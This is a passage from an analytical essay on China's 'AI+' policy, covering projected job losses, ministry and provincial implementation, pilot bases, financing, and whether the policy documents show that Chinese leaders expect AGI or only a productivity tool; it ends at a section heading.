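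*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026) models a much larger shock. In its model, fitted to American data, AI learns from workers, raises productivity and displaces those who can't renegotiate their jobs. Productivity triples and employment falls by 23%, with half of the loss in the first five years. If China's cities followed the same path, about 54 million people would lose their jobs in five years. Urban unemployment would reach about 16% if all of them kept looking for work.

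China's measures weren't designed for job losses on that scale. The Huanqiu commentary says the government hoped to subsidise more than 10 million training places in 2026, for all purposes combined. Gong cites an official estimate that China is short of more than five million AI professionals, but even if retrained workers filled all those posts, that would offset only a tenth of the loss. Unemployment insurance is meant for people between jobs and can't support a large part of the workforce permanently.

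The job creation measures also assume that AI will keep needing workers. The General Office wants China's inland provinces to take on smart device manufacturing and data labelling, in which workers tag images and text so that AI can learn from them. It would be strange to build up these industries while expecting AI to do the work itself soon.

So the measures assume job losses that are serious in some occupations and places, happen over years, and leave most people able to find other work. Chinese commentators tend to describe the problem the same way. Qiu Chaoyi, writing on Huanqiu in January 2026, compared AI to the steam engine and the assembly line, which destroyed some jobs and created others. In Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Wang Song of the Central Party School predicts at worst a temporary "Engels' pause", the decades in early industrial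 Britain when output grew but wages stagnated. That pause lasted for much of a working life, so the comparison is less reassuring than Wang seems to intend.

Some experts are less sure. Cai Fang, one of China's best-known labour economists, has said that the effects visible so far may be "only the beginning", and wants the government to prepare before the impact arrives. Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, told Beijing Daily (2026) that the internet's strength was connecting people, while AI's is replacing them. A year earlier, an NDRC explainer promoting the AI+ opinion had drawn the same contrast with the internet but called AI's strength "empowerment". Zhang still thinks China can manage the change if it comes gradually, and sees no need to magnify people's fears.

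The General Office seems to have allowed for the possibility that job losses from AI might not be gradual. In the last task before the closing section, it adds AI to the risks covered by the government's mechanism for preventing large-scale unemployment and orders officials to draw up contingency plans. The August 2025 opinion had called only for risk assessments. Fourteen months later, officials were preparing for a shock that would push unemployment above the ceiling in their five-year plan, which they had not changed.

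## How the policy reaches ministries, provinces and firms

The State Council gave the AI+ initiative no budget and left officials to work out most of the details. Sheehan calls this style of policymaking "call-and-response". The leadership announces that a technology matters, and ministries, local officials, companies, investors and universities respond with their own projects, hoping for promotions, subsidies or profits.

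In 2018, Sheehan collected examples of local AI projects that followed the State Council's 2017 AI plan. Police in Beijing's Changping district spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people through security cameras. An engineering university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved in. Many such projects waste money, but Sheehan thinks a campaign can still be worthwhile overall if the technology is useful in enough places.

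AI+ is modelled on Internet+, the 2015 campaign to bring traditional businesses online, which Singer (2025) describes in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*. Beijing signalled what it wanted when China was already creating an average of 238 venture funds a year. Private investors backed promising firms in the coastal cities, state-backed funds invested inland, and local governments competed to become technology hubs. Many projects failed, but some succeeded. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI startups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017.

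Sheehan watched Internet+ up close and believes it had a real effect, but also suspects that China's technology boom of the 2010s was as much a product of the wider economic boom as a cause of it. A campaign launched during a boom will look successful whether or not it worked, so Internet+ is a weaker precedent for AI+ than Chinese officials seem to think.

### The ministries' plans

The NDRC coordinates the AI+ policy and, according to Sheehan, wrote the opinion that the State Council issued. It was also among the first to respond, issuing *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025) with the National Energy Administration within ten days of the opinion's publication. They addressed this plan to central state-owned enterprises, industry associations, and every province's energy administration and development and reform commission (the NDRC's local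 counterpart). Provinces therefore received the policy first as a general order to their governments, then as a list of energy tasks for their planners.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other bodies followed with *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (2026). In September 2026 MIIT added a plan for software, which Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) summarises.

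| Sector | Deadline | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2027 | Five or more specialised large models in deep use; ten or more demonstration projects; 100 typical uses explored; 100 technical standards |
| Manufacturing | 2027 | Three to five general-purpose large models in deep use; 1,000 industrial agents; 100 datasets; 500 typical uses; 1,000 benchmark enterprises |
| Software | 2028 | AI coding tools in more than 20,000 major software firms; 100 benchmark uses of agents; five or more open-source projects |

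These targets are much easier to check than the State Council's 70% and 90%, because an official can count models and projects. Some are also easy to meet. For example, MIIT can "select" 1,000 benchmark enterprises by drawing up a list. The target for "deep" use of general-purpose models is more demanding, but the ministry doesn't define "deep".

According to Xinhua, MIIT wants the coding tools to make China's software industry more competitive. Xinhua does not mention faster AI research, which American laboratories hope to get from such tools.

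The ministries have continued to act since publishing their plans. In November 2026 the energy regulator proposed a list of 93 "AI+" pilot projects after an expert review, Yicai reported. The one project Yicai named would help engineers decide how to maintain the main equipment in electricity substations.

The NDRC has also begun to find places where firms can test new technology. On 20 October 2026 it released a list of 136 major projects, as Zhu Yanran (2026) reports in *国家发改委推出首批136项标志性重大应用场景项目*. The list covers AI and other technologies, such as energy storage. In mining, the NDRC wants to open more than 2,800 mines to suppliers of driverless vehicles, sensors and cloud computing. Its spokesperson, Li Chao, described this as a change in industrial policy, from marking out industrial parks and handing out resources towards giving firms opportunities and rules. Letting a company test its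 trucks in a state-owned mine also costs the government much less than subsidising the company.

### Provinces and pilot bases

Some provinces were acting on AI+ before the State Council issued its opinion. In April 2025, four months earlier, Guangdong's AI and robotics office published a list of 30 types of AI+ use in manufacturing, education, medicine and safety. The office was carrying out the province's own policy as well as the brief instruction in the premier's report. Beijing's planners could therefore draw on what provinces were already doing, which is another reason not to read the opinion purely as the leadership's vision of the future.

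Provinces have since adapted the policy to their own strengths. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong aim for "global AI competitiveness" in their plans for 2026 to 2030, according to Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026). Anhui is concentrating on AI chips.

Xinhua reported that by December 2026 China had more than 30 of the national pilot bases the opinion ordered. Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, has six, and Zhejiang Daily's *走出实验室，AI如何落地千行百业* (2026) describes what they do.

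The medical base tests AI before hospitals rely on it. If a company claims that its program can spot early stomach cancer on a scan, a hospital needs to know whether it does so for different patients and scanners. The base has organised nearly 300 senior doctors from 64 specialities to design the tests. It also runs an online catalogue where developers can apply for datasets, models and computing power.

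The robotics base gives robots more realistic places to practise than a laboratory. One startup's robot never missed when picking up objects in the laboratory but often failed on a real production line. The base has also asked cleaners to wear head-mounted devices that record how they work, so that robots can learn from the data.

Companies at the petrochemical base can open their plants and local data to a joint project without having to sell their data. They share the rights to the resulting model and later receive part of its earnings. The base tests models in working plants, where a mistake could cause an explosion, so people keep control of the final step.

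Managers told Zhejiang Daily that they struggle to find people who understand both AI and the industry. The bases also can't rely entirely on public money or run purely as businesses, and they are still looking for ways to support themselves.

The problems extend beyond Zhejiang. In *抓好AI应用中试基地建设*, an article for the state newspaper Economic Daily, Xu and Pan (2026) write that the national programme is at an early stage, with bases whose roles overlap, poor operating arrangements and unclear ways of making money. They blame weak links with industry and advise regions with little industry to use their neighbours' bases before building their own. These faults are familiar in call-and-response policy, because a local government gets credit for having a base whether or not firms need it.

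### Who pays

The ministries leave much of the cost to others. MIIT encourages local governments to give firms "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which help pay for computing power and the use of AI models. For central support, the ministry mostly refers to existing funding channels. It also wants the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund to attract other investors, and it promises policies that support the first buyers of new products, who take the greatest risk that a product won't work.

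Banks provide more funding. In the DigiChina collection, Triolo writes that in March 2026 some major Chinese banks were aiming for about 30% growth in loans to innovative companies. Lending to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025.

### A steelworks in Nanjing

Nanjing Steel, a large steelmaker in eastern China, is an example of how a firm fits into this chain. A blast furnace reaches more than 2,000°C inside, so nobody can look in to check the iron. Workers used to judge the temperature from the colour and shape of the flames, a skill that could take ten years to learn, and they often couldn't tell whether the iron was good until it came out.

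The company launched an AI model for steelmaking called Yuanye on 21 June 2025, two months before the AI+ opinion. It developed the model with Huawei, according to *AI助力炼钢提“智”增“绿”* (Zhu Cheng, 2026). More than a thousand sensors measure the temperature, pressure, gas flow and movement of material in the furnace. The system combines exact calculations from these readings with probability estimates to forecast the furnace's temperature trend over the next two hours, with an accuracy above 90%. When something looks wrong, the system warns the operators and advises them on what to do.

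The results look impressive, but the figures come from the company itself. Nanjing Daily's *大模型“进”高炉，老行当“炼”出新精彩* (2026) reports that the share of iron in the top grade rose from 80% to 99% and that the cost of making a tonne fell by 200 yuan. Using AI to choose the mix of ores saves the company more than 300 million yuan a year.

Nanjing Steel was already doing much of what MIIT recommended for the steel industry in its January 2026 plan. The plan's appendix on individual industries begins with steel, and the uses of AI it recommends include monitoring equipment, adjusting the production process and predicting quality. In June the national pilot base for metallurgy opened in Nanjing. Nanjing Daily reported that a vice-governor, the mayor and an MIIT official attended. Nanjing Steel is one of the base's leaders, alongside another steelmaker, a state-owned research group and a local development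 zone. They plan to build datasets, models and a test platform for the whole industry.

So the furnace model isn't a result of AI+. Sheehan warns that officials sometimes use such policies to claim credit for what was happening anyway. But the pilot base could still help other steelworks copy the model.

Nanjing Steel's example will be hard to copy. The company spent years organising its data before launching Yuanye, and it collects data at more than a million points. A smaller steelworks with few sensors could buy the same model but would have little data to use with it.

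### Will it fall short?

Singer and Sheehan both doubted in September 2025 that AI+ would work as well as Internet+ had. Sheehan made the fuller case, starting with local governments' finances. Their income from selling land had fallen with the property market, and their tax revenue had been largely flat since 2021. The research firm Rhodium Group put fiscal revenue at about 25% of GDP in 2015 and a projected 19% in 2025. Some local governments had stopped paying staff and contractors on time, or were raising money through dubious fines. Officials in that position can't easily subsidise the AI projects they announce.

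Sheehan also notes, however, that the shortage is less severe in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, which have many of the companies needed to develop AI products. Once these places show that a use of AI makes money, private firms elsewhere could adopt it without subsidies. The distribution of pilot bases fits this argument, since Zhejiang alone has up to a fifth of them. But the argument is stronger for success in rich provinces than for meeting the State Council's goal of 90% adoption by 2030.

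Officials can also do some things without much money, such as opening up data or trying out a product. The opinion lets them do so with less fear of punishment if the attempt fails, which Sheehan calls "policy as permission." The NDRC has since weakened that protection. On the day the NDRC released its 136 projects, Yicai reported the agency's warning that it would hold people responsible for heavy losses caused by blind investment. A cautious official might conclude that only small pilots are safe.

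The argument about private money has held up less well. According to data Sheehan cited from ITJuzi, a Chinese company that tracks startup funding, private investment in Chinese AI companies peaked at about $25 billion in 2021 and fell to $8.6 billion in 2024. Sheehan thought that investors had lost trust in the government after years of erratic policy and wouldn't rush into whatever it promoted next. Singer argued that without patient investors, most AI+ projects would stall before they solved the problems of putting AI to use.

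Investors came back within a year. Funding for Chinese AI passed 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to ITJuzi data in Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). That six-month total is nearly twice the full-year peak in 2021, if ITJuzi counted the same kinds of deals. One investor complained that startups now set the price and give funds as little as three days to accept it.

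Founders and early investors can also cash out more easily. The Chinese AI developer MiniMax is already listed in Hong Kong. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was planning to list there too, and DeepSeek was aiming to list in Shanghai as early as the second quarter of 2027, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026).

China still has far less money for AI than the United States. *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that American AI companies raised more than $380 billion in venture funding between 2023 and 2026, while Chinese startups raised barely a tenth of that. The estimate is hard to reconcile with ITJuzi's figures, because a tenth would be about $38 billion, less than ITJuzi counted in six months. Boston Consulting Group may have used a narrower definition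 or stopped counting early in 2026. Yap runs the Asian arm of a financing company and so has a professional interest in startups seeking new sources of money, but the gap is large by any count.

For AI+, the distribution of funding matters more than the total. DeepSeek alone raised $7.4 billion in June 2026, a record according to Dina (2026) in *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*. That was about a sixth of all the funding ITJuzi counted in the first half of the year. A startup that adapts AI for village clinics may have received little of this money. But Yap points out that firms building applications on existing models may not need vast sums, and that their customers can pay for some of the development.

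The policy may not have caused the recovery, either. Dina attributes the boom partly to American pressure, and AI investment rose elsewhere while it fell in China. The recovery removes one of Sheehan's reasons for expecting AI+ to fail, but it doesn't show that the call-and-response system is working again.

The objection that has held up best is that AI is hard to integrate. During Internet+, a restaurant could join a delivery platform and start taking orders with little change to its kitchen. As Singer points out, a hospital can't simply install ChatGPT. It has to fit AI into its medical routines and other computer systems and comply with the law, which takes months or years. Sheehan adds that this work needs either skilled staff inside the firm or specialised startups, and that state-owned enterprises, the firms the Party can most easily mobilise, aren't known for skill or speed with new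 technology.

Optimists reply that every country faces this problem and that China has unusually good conditions for solving it, with robot makers close to the factories that would use their products. Besides Nanjing Steel, another success is ZTE's manufacturing base in the same city, where AI agents arrange the warehouse overnight for the next day's orders. According to Xinhua, ZTE says this has cut the distance travelled to collect materials from more than 400 kilometres a month to about 160.

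But both are large companies with technical staff. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, said in China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) that the main obstacles in manufacturing are strict requirements for data and reliability, the variety of production settings, and cost, rather than the limits of AI models. If that's right, better models won't solve the problem unless they are also cheaper, more reliable or much easier to adapt.

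### The diffusion deficit

Ding argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is worse at adopting technology than at inventing it. If he is right, the problem is broader than a shortage of money or engineers, and another adoption campaign may run into the same weaknesses as earlier ones.

One possible reason, according to Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, in the DigiChina collection, is that China relies more than the United States on state universities and institutes for scientific breakthroughs, and less on company laboratories. Researchers are often cut off from the firms that know what customers want. The final plan devotes a chapter to strengthening companies' role in innovation, which Murphy reads as a tacit admission that the problem is getting worse.

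Sheehan rejects the general thesis but still expected this campaign to disappoint, because there was no longer enough money to fund the usual methods. Sheehan thought that if AI did spread widely in China over the next five to ten years, it would be because of an economic recovery, cheaper and simpler technology, and determined entrepreneurs.

The 2026 figures give each of them some support. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people use generative AI, so China does not seem generally unable to spread technology. But only about a tenth of larger manufacturers use large models to change their business, which is the deeper kind of use AI+ is meant to bring about. Sheehan expects policies of this type to have most of their effect within about two years, which for AI+ means by late 2027.

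### What officials are rewarded for

Officials along this chain earn credit mainly for things their superiors can see and count, such as pilot bases, model factories and data centres. Computing capacity for AI rose by 177% in the year to June 2026, according to the MIIT figures that Xinhua cites. These rewards are much better evidence of what Beijing wants from officials now than of what Xi and his colleagues expect AI to be able to do in 2030.

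Most organizations in this chain could do little with an order to build AGI. A county government can help a factory buy an inspection system, but building AGI would take a few strong laboratories and a great many chips.

This doesn't fully explain why AGI is missing from the chain, because the Chinese state can also pick a few organisations and give them a difficult research task. It already does some of this for advanced AI. MIIT's manufacturing plan calls for laboratories to study brain-inspired intelligence and "world models", which are AI systems that learn how their surroundings behave. The state's AI investment fund also took a stake in DeepSeek. China Money Network reports that the fund received voting rights and could sell at any time, while commercial investors had no votes and had to hold their shares for five years. The stake shows that the state wants influence over a leading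 AI developer, but a government could want that whether it expected AGI or just a very valuable company.

Sheehan infers the leaders' priorities from how they use scarce resources. AI+ was likely to be their largest effort to direct money, chips, skilled people and officials' attention, and it focused on applications. That is good evidence that applications come first for now. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because the AI+ plans don't order chips or money to be moved from China's leading laboratories to factories and clinics, and investors gave those laboratories far more money in 2026 than before.

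## The case that leaders expect a powerful tool

The tool reading starts from what Beijing has ordered officials to do and infers what its leaders expect. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The most authoritative documents on AI direct scarce money, chips and official attention to applications.
2. They set goals for how widely people and firms use AI, but none for how capable AI should become.
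3. They give general AI at most one hedged line.
4. So the leadership's working expectation is a technology that raises productivity, not AGI.

A working expectation is the future that leaders plan around, even if they privately think another is possible.

### Who holds this view

The day after the State Council published the AI+ opinion, Trivium China argued that the document, taken at face value, shows China racing against its own demographic and economic problems rather than against the United States to AGI. About 22% of Chinese people are over 60, and that share should reach 32.5% by 2035. But Trivium China also noted that state-backed institutes work on frontier models, and thought it highly likely that China was pursuing frontier AI for military use.

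Sheehan reads the opinion as a plan for using "the AI of today-ish" to reach the Party's existing goals, and concludes that applications are likely still its top priority. Concordia AI's newsletter on the five-year plan also judged that Beijing was focused on nearer-term uses. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology "rather than focusing exclusively on frontier innovation". That wording leaves room for some focus on the frontier.

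Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina collection, focuses more on what companies learn from the documents. Costigan calls Beijing's signals on AGI "tellingly sparse" but also tellingly "existent". Chinese developers can talk about building AGI, as DeepSeek's founder does, but they know the government doesn't want it to become China's only approach to AI.

Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy at Nankai University, gave a Chinese version of this argument at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's “AI+” Policy*, Gong said that the AI+ opinion doesn't mention AGI or chips. The opinion does mention chips, and calls for breakthroughs in them. Gong added that leaving out AGI doesn't mean the government fails to understand its importance, only that it emphasizes adoption more.

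All of these writers say that applications come first. That is easier to defend than the claim that China's leaders don't expect AGI. People often treat the two claims as one, which makes the view that leaders expect a powerful tool more persuasive than it should be.

An article in The Wire China comes closer to supporting the stronger claim. It reports that most of China's influential policy advisers are unconvinced that AGI is imminent and see today's AI as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. It adds that whether the top leaders would want AGI is unclear. This is evidence about beliefs and not just priorities, but the beliefs are those of advisers rather than the leaders themselves.

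VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, draws the contrast more sharply, describing China as "obsessed with state control and adoption" and America as obsessed with reaching superintelligence first. But VandeHei also writes that both countries think whoever has the most powerful AI will win the coming decades economically and militarily. Leaders who believed that would expect AI to do much more than improve factories.

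### Testing the premises

The documents direct resources mainly to applications, but they cover only part of China's spending on AI. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, considered China's AI effort more broadly in early 2025, when it staged a debate between a "believer" and a "sceptic" about whether China was racing to AGI.

The sceptic's best evidence was that China had spread its AI chips across many smaller clusters, which were often underused. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. The believer had argued that China lacked advanced chips because of American export controls, and would build large clusters if it could get them. The sceptic replied that someone would have brought the existing chips together if there had been real conviction that AGI was near.

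ChinaTalk thought the sceptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. But the scattered chips are weaker evidence than the sceptic suggests, because local governments had been building data centres to meet their own targets, whatever Xi believed about AGI. The scattering shows that Beijing hadn't made concentrating chips a priority by early 2025. That could be because its leaders saw AI as a powerful tool, or because they were slow to control the provinces.

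Funding is somewhat better evidence that leaders expect a powerful tool. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan over five years for AI, spread across chips, data, robots, new materials and low-altitude flight. A state bank preparing for AGI would probably have concentrated the money on fewer areas.

The second premise, about adoption goals, is true but doesn't prove much. A ministry can tell hospitals to use AI, but it can't usefully order scientists to make a discovery by 2027. Governments that want more capable AI can more easily set targets for inputs such as computing power. China's planners also want more computing power, but the final plan calls only for assessing the case for very large clusters.

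The third premise slightly understates how often general AI appears, because the final plan also mentions "brain-like general intelligence" in a box on science. The State Council's earlier AI plan, from 2017, covered mathematical models and theory for "data-driven" general AI. The newsletter High Capacity stresses that this was a single passing mention, while Johnson (2025) cites the same words as a sign that the Party's idea of frontier AI has always included AGI.

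In April 2023 the Politburo called for the development of general AI, but what officials did next suggests that the leadership didn't want a crash programme. A couple of months later, a *People's Daily* commentary described general AI as AI that can do many tasks, and said it was at an early stage. The industry ministry then included general AI in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects the ministry described aimed to set up data centres with just 1,024 graphics chips by 2025, about a hundredth of the size of the largest American clusters of the time.

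The premises are broadly true, with some qualifications. The inference from them to the conclusion is weaker, because a government can also spread AI to reach AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes state-backed bodies in that city putting AI into businesses and daily life partly to help it become more intelligent and evolve into AGI. If China's national leaders thought the same way, all three premises could be true and the conclusion false.

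### Could the plans be a smokescreen?

Julian Gewirtz, a historian of China who served in the Biden administration, has asked whether the public focus on applications might hide a real focus on AGI. Sheehan accepts that this can't be ruled out, and that China may be putting considerable resources into a secret programme. But Sheehan argues that resources are scarce, so the direction of the Party's largest AI effort likely shows what it most wants.

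This reply is a good answer to the idea that AI+ is only a cover story. A government that wanted to hide an AGI programme could say nothing, which would be much easier than asking every ministry and province to spend years putting AI into farms and clinics. The reply is weaker against the possibility of a secret programme alongside AI+, because training a leading model takes a few thousand people and a lot of chips, and Beijing could find both without cancelling the rest of the policy.

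China's leaders would have a motive to keep an AGI programme secret. In November 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. If Beijing announced a similar programme, Washington would have another reason to fund its own and to tighten export controls on chips.

But China hasn't tried very hard to hide its interest in AGI. The Politburo used the term in 2023, the five-year plan uses it, and the heads of several Chinese companies say AGI is their goal. If there is a cover-up, it would have to be of the scale of the state's effort.

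If Beijing would keep quiet about AGI whether or not it was pursuing it, its silence is not evidence for or against a secret AGI programme.

### Could they be following fashion?

Chinese technology policy sometimes follows global trends. Trivium China gives the example of the metaverse, the shared virtual world that Mark Zuckerberg promoted as the next stage of the internet. Within a year, Chinese officials had adopted the term, and national and local governments issued policies to develop the metaverse, mostly for industrial uses of virtual reality. Anyone who read these policies as a forecast would have thought China's leaders expected people to spend much of their lives in virtual worlds.

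The example is a reason to be careful with enthusiastic language in the AI+ opinion, and it also affects how we should read the line on general AI in the final plan. In August 2025, Trivium China predicted that China might issue a policy on AGI if the rest of the world kept talking about it, because Beijing wouldn't want to be left behind. The line appeared seven months later. It is only twelve characters long, not the whole policy Trivium China had in mind, but the prediction shows that leaders who doubted AGI could still have approved it.

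Fashion explains the earlier silence about AGI less well. American companies were already talking constantly about AGI in August 2025, so Chinese drafters who simply copied fashionable terms would probably have included it. They also mentioned the metaverse, which was no longer fashionable by then. The silence therefore looks more like a deliberate choice, although the fashion in China after DeepSeek's success was for applications.

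### Do economic planners just write about economics?

The NDRC wrote the AI+ opinion and led the drafting of the five-year plan. Its job is to manage the economy, so we would expect it to write about productivity even if Xi privately believed that AGI was two years away. The documents' focus on productivity is therefore weak evidence of what China's leaders expect from AI.

One way to test this objection is to look outside economic planning, at what soldiers have written about AGI. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) discussed its effects on war in the Chinese military's official newspaper, seven months before the opinion. The article shows that the subject wasn't taboo and that the silence in economic documents doesn't extend to the whole state. But armies study many wars they don't expect to fight, and two writers in a newspaper don't set military policy.

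The security services seem to worry instead about what enemies could do with AI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's spy chief, publicly warned that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten its political system, VandeHei reports. Someone who thought of AI as a powerful tool could easily share this worry.

Xi's words matter most because his role isn't limited to one ministry's work. OODA Loop's *China Has a Different Vision for AI. It Might Be Smarter* reports that Xi has said little about AGI recently and wants China's AI industry to be "strongly oriented toward applications". That makes it harder to attribute the emphasis on applications entirely to the NDRC. But Xi's public speeches are also instructions to officials, so they have some of the same limits as the plans.

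### How much the silence is worth

We can estimate how far silence on AGI should change someone's mind by comparing how likely it would be under each belief. Let the "tool belief" be that China's leaders don't expect AGI within the plan period, and the "AGI belief" be that they do. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | tool belief) ÷ P(evidence | AGI belief)

P(evidence | tool belief) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the leaders hold the tool belief. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

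Suppose someone starts out thinking the tool belief and the AGI belief are equally likely. If leaders held the tool belief, they would have little reason to mention AGI, so the chance that the AI+ opinion would leave it out might be 0.9. If they held the AGI belief, the chance might be 0.6, because they could still have left it out for secrecy, or because the opinion was written for ministries that run hospitals and factories. The omission would then be 1.5 times as likely under the tool belief, so the odds become 1.5 to 1, and the probability of the tool belief rises from 50% to 60%.

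That is a small change for what Trivium China called a "glaring omission". The omission would be very likely if leaders expected a powerful tool, but also fairly likely if they expected AGI.

Then the final plan comes out in March 2026 with its line on general AI. Suppose such a line is twice as likely under the AGI belief as under the tool belief. The odds of the tool belief halve to 0.75 to 1, and its probability falls to about 43%, lower than where it started.

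These results depend heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Except where the first column says otherwise, each row uses the numbers above.

| Illustrative assumption | Tool belief after the 2025 silence | Tool belief after the 2026 line |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers above | 60% | 43% |
| The reader starts at 80% for the tool belief | 86% | 75% |
| Silence has a probability of only 0.3 under the AGI belief | 75% | 60% |
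| Silence has a probability of 0.8 under the AGI belief | 53% | 36% |
| The 2026 line is equally likely under both beliefs | 60% | 60% |

Someone who thinks China follows fashion should prefer the last row, and someone who suspects concealment should prefer the one above it. Much of the disagreement over the documents is about these probabilities, which nobody can measure because we can't rerun Chinese politics with different leaders.

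The calculation also treats the 2026 line as a simple mention, but its wording matters. Suppose leaders with the AGI belief had a 40% chance of making a firm commitment to AGI in the plan and a 30% chance of including a tentative line. Leaders with the tool belief had a 5% chance of making a firm commitment and the same 30% chance of including a tentative line. Any mention is then twice as likely under the AGI belief, at 70% against 35%. But the planners asked officials only to "explore", and a tentative line like that is equally likely under both beliefs, so the probability of the tool belief stays at 60%.

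The NDRC's explainer and the paragraph on AI in the Party's October 2025 recommendations don't mention AGI either. But the NDRC was behind both the opinion and the explainer, and the recommendations came out two months later under the same leadership, so the three omissions are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Treating them as independent, each as strong as the opinion, would raise the probability that leaders expect a powerful tool from 50% to 77%, which is too much.

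The same calculation applies to other evidence. The modest growth figures for 2030 and 2035 probably give stronger support than the silence does to the view that leaders expect AI to be a powerful tool.

### What other governments wrote

The easiest of these assumptions to check, at least roughly, is the 0.6 probability that leaders who believe in AGI would stay silent about it. If governments that take AGI seriously also publish plans for spreading AI sector by sector, China's decision to publish one is weak evidence of what its leaders expect.

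The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) is the closest match to AI+. The Commission adopted it six weeks after the State Council published the opinion. The strategy has programmes for eleven areas, including healthcare, manufacturing, energy, farming and the public sector, and about €1 billion to support them. The Commission was worried about slow adoption, since only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI.

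The strategy also mentions AGI, in a section called "Supporting AI as a production factor", meaning an input like labour or capital. The Commission writes there that advances in memory, reasoning and autonomous behaviour are "paving the way towards" AGI, which it defines as AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. It then announces competitions to build open frontier models and offers the projects free access to public supercomputers. So in the same section, the Commission treated AI as an input to each sector and expected progress towards AGI.

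The Commission gave no date for AGI in the strategy, but its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had said in May 2025 that AI was expected to approach human reasoning as early as 2026. Five months after her statement, the Commission promised farmers a platform for finding AI tools.

Britain's plan is a better test of what silence about AGI shows. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) never mentions AGI. Many of its 50 recommendations, such as appointing AI champions for key industries, would fit easily into the AI+ opinion. It describes AI helping to read chest scans and mark schoolwork, and it cites Jeffrey Ding's book on why the spread of technology matters more to a country's power than inventing it.

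But Matt Clifford, the technology entrepreneur who wrote the plan, clearly expected a great deal from AI. He had helped organise the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments discussed the dangers of the most advanced systems. In the plan, he writes that if progress continues at the pace of the previous five years, AI will be "a dominant factor in economic performance and national security" by 2029. He wanted a government unit to secure a British stake in frontier AI, and at least twenty times more public computing capacity for research by 2030.

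Clifford also explains why someone unsure about the future of AI would support both adoption and frontier research. Adoption benefits the country even if progress slows, and frontier research gives it a stake in the most advanced systems if progress continues. Chinese leaders who saw a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 could reason the same way, and might write much the same plan as leaders who saw a 3% chance.

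The American case is less clear. Martin Chorzempa, in the DigiChina collection, finds "striking similarities" between China's plan and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), since both governments want to speed up the development and spread of AI. The White House describes AI as a race, but President Trump's opening statement describes the goal as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which he doesn't define in terms of AGI.

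The beliefs behind the American plan are also unclear. VandeHei describes American thinking as a belief that the first nation to reach superintelligence "wins everything". But David Sacks, one of the three officials who signed the plan, wrote a few weeks after its release that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. The United States is therefore a poor example of a government that published an adoption plan despite being sure AGI was coming.

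Britain and the EU weaken the inference from the format of AI+. Both had leaders or advisers who expected very powerful AI, yet both published plans that divided AI by sector or use and promoted its adoption. Britain's plan also shows that searching a document for the term AGI is a poor way to find out what its author expects. Two cases are too few to settle whether the right probability is 0.6 or 0.8, but they suggest that 0.3 is too low.

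The comparison still leaves some evidence for the tool reading, because Britain and the EU each published a view of where AI was going. Clifford gave a date by which AI might dominate the economy, and the Commission said current advances were leading towards AGI. The Chinese planners asked officials to explore paths to general AI but didn't say how far along any of them China was. That difference favours the tool reading a little, though Chinese planners must agree their text with many more departments than Clifford had to, and they tend to leave out whatever is in dispute.

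The governments also differ on how to share out computing power. Clifford warned that "spreading large amounts of compute thinly will have little impact", and wanted programme directors who could give large amounts to a few important projects. The State Council also asked for very large clusters, but wanted computing power to be "accessible to all", even though China has fewer advanced chips than it wants. "Accessible to all" is probably the wording in the AI+ opinion that is hardest to explain if China's leaders expected AGI soon.

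## The case that diffusion and general AI are pursued together

On the combined reading, spreading AI and building AGI are parts of one project. China's leaders could be putting AI into clinics and steelworks partly to pay for AGI or to learn how to build it. Supporters of this reading disagree about whether the leaders believe in AGI or the scientists and companies below them do.

The simplest argument that China is pursuing diffusion and general AI together comes from an article in The Wire China about two strong Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. The models shocked people who thought Chinese laboratories weren't working at the frontier. The article traces that mistake to analysts who took Beijing's focus on deployment as a sign that China is "not AGI-pilled", slang for not being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. The models show that frontier research can thrive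 under a national policy of diffusion. But companies built them, so they are weak evidence of what Xi Jinping thinks.

### Two supports of one strategy

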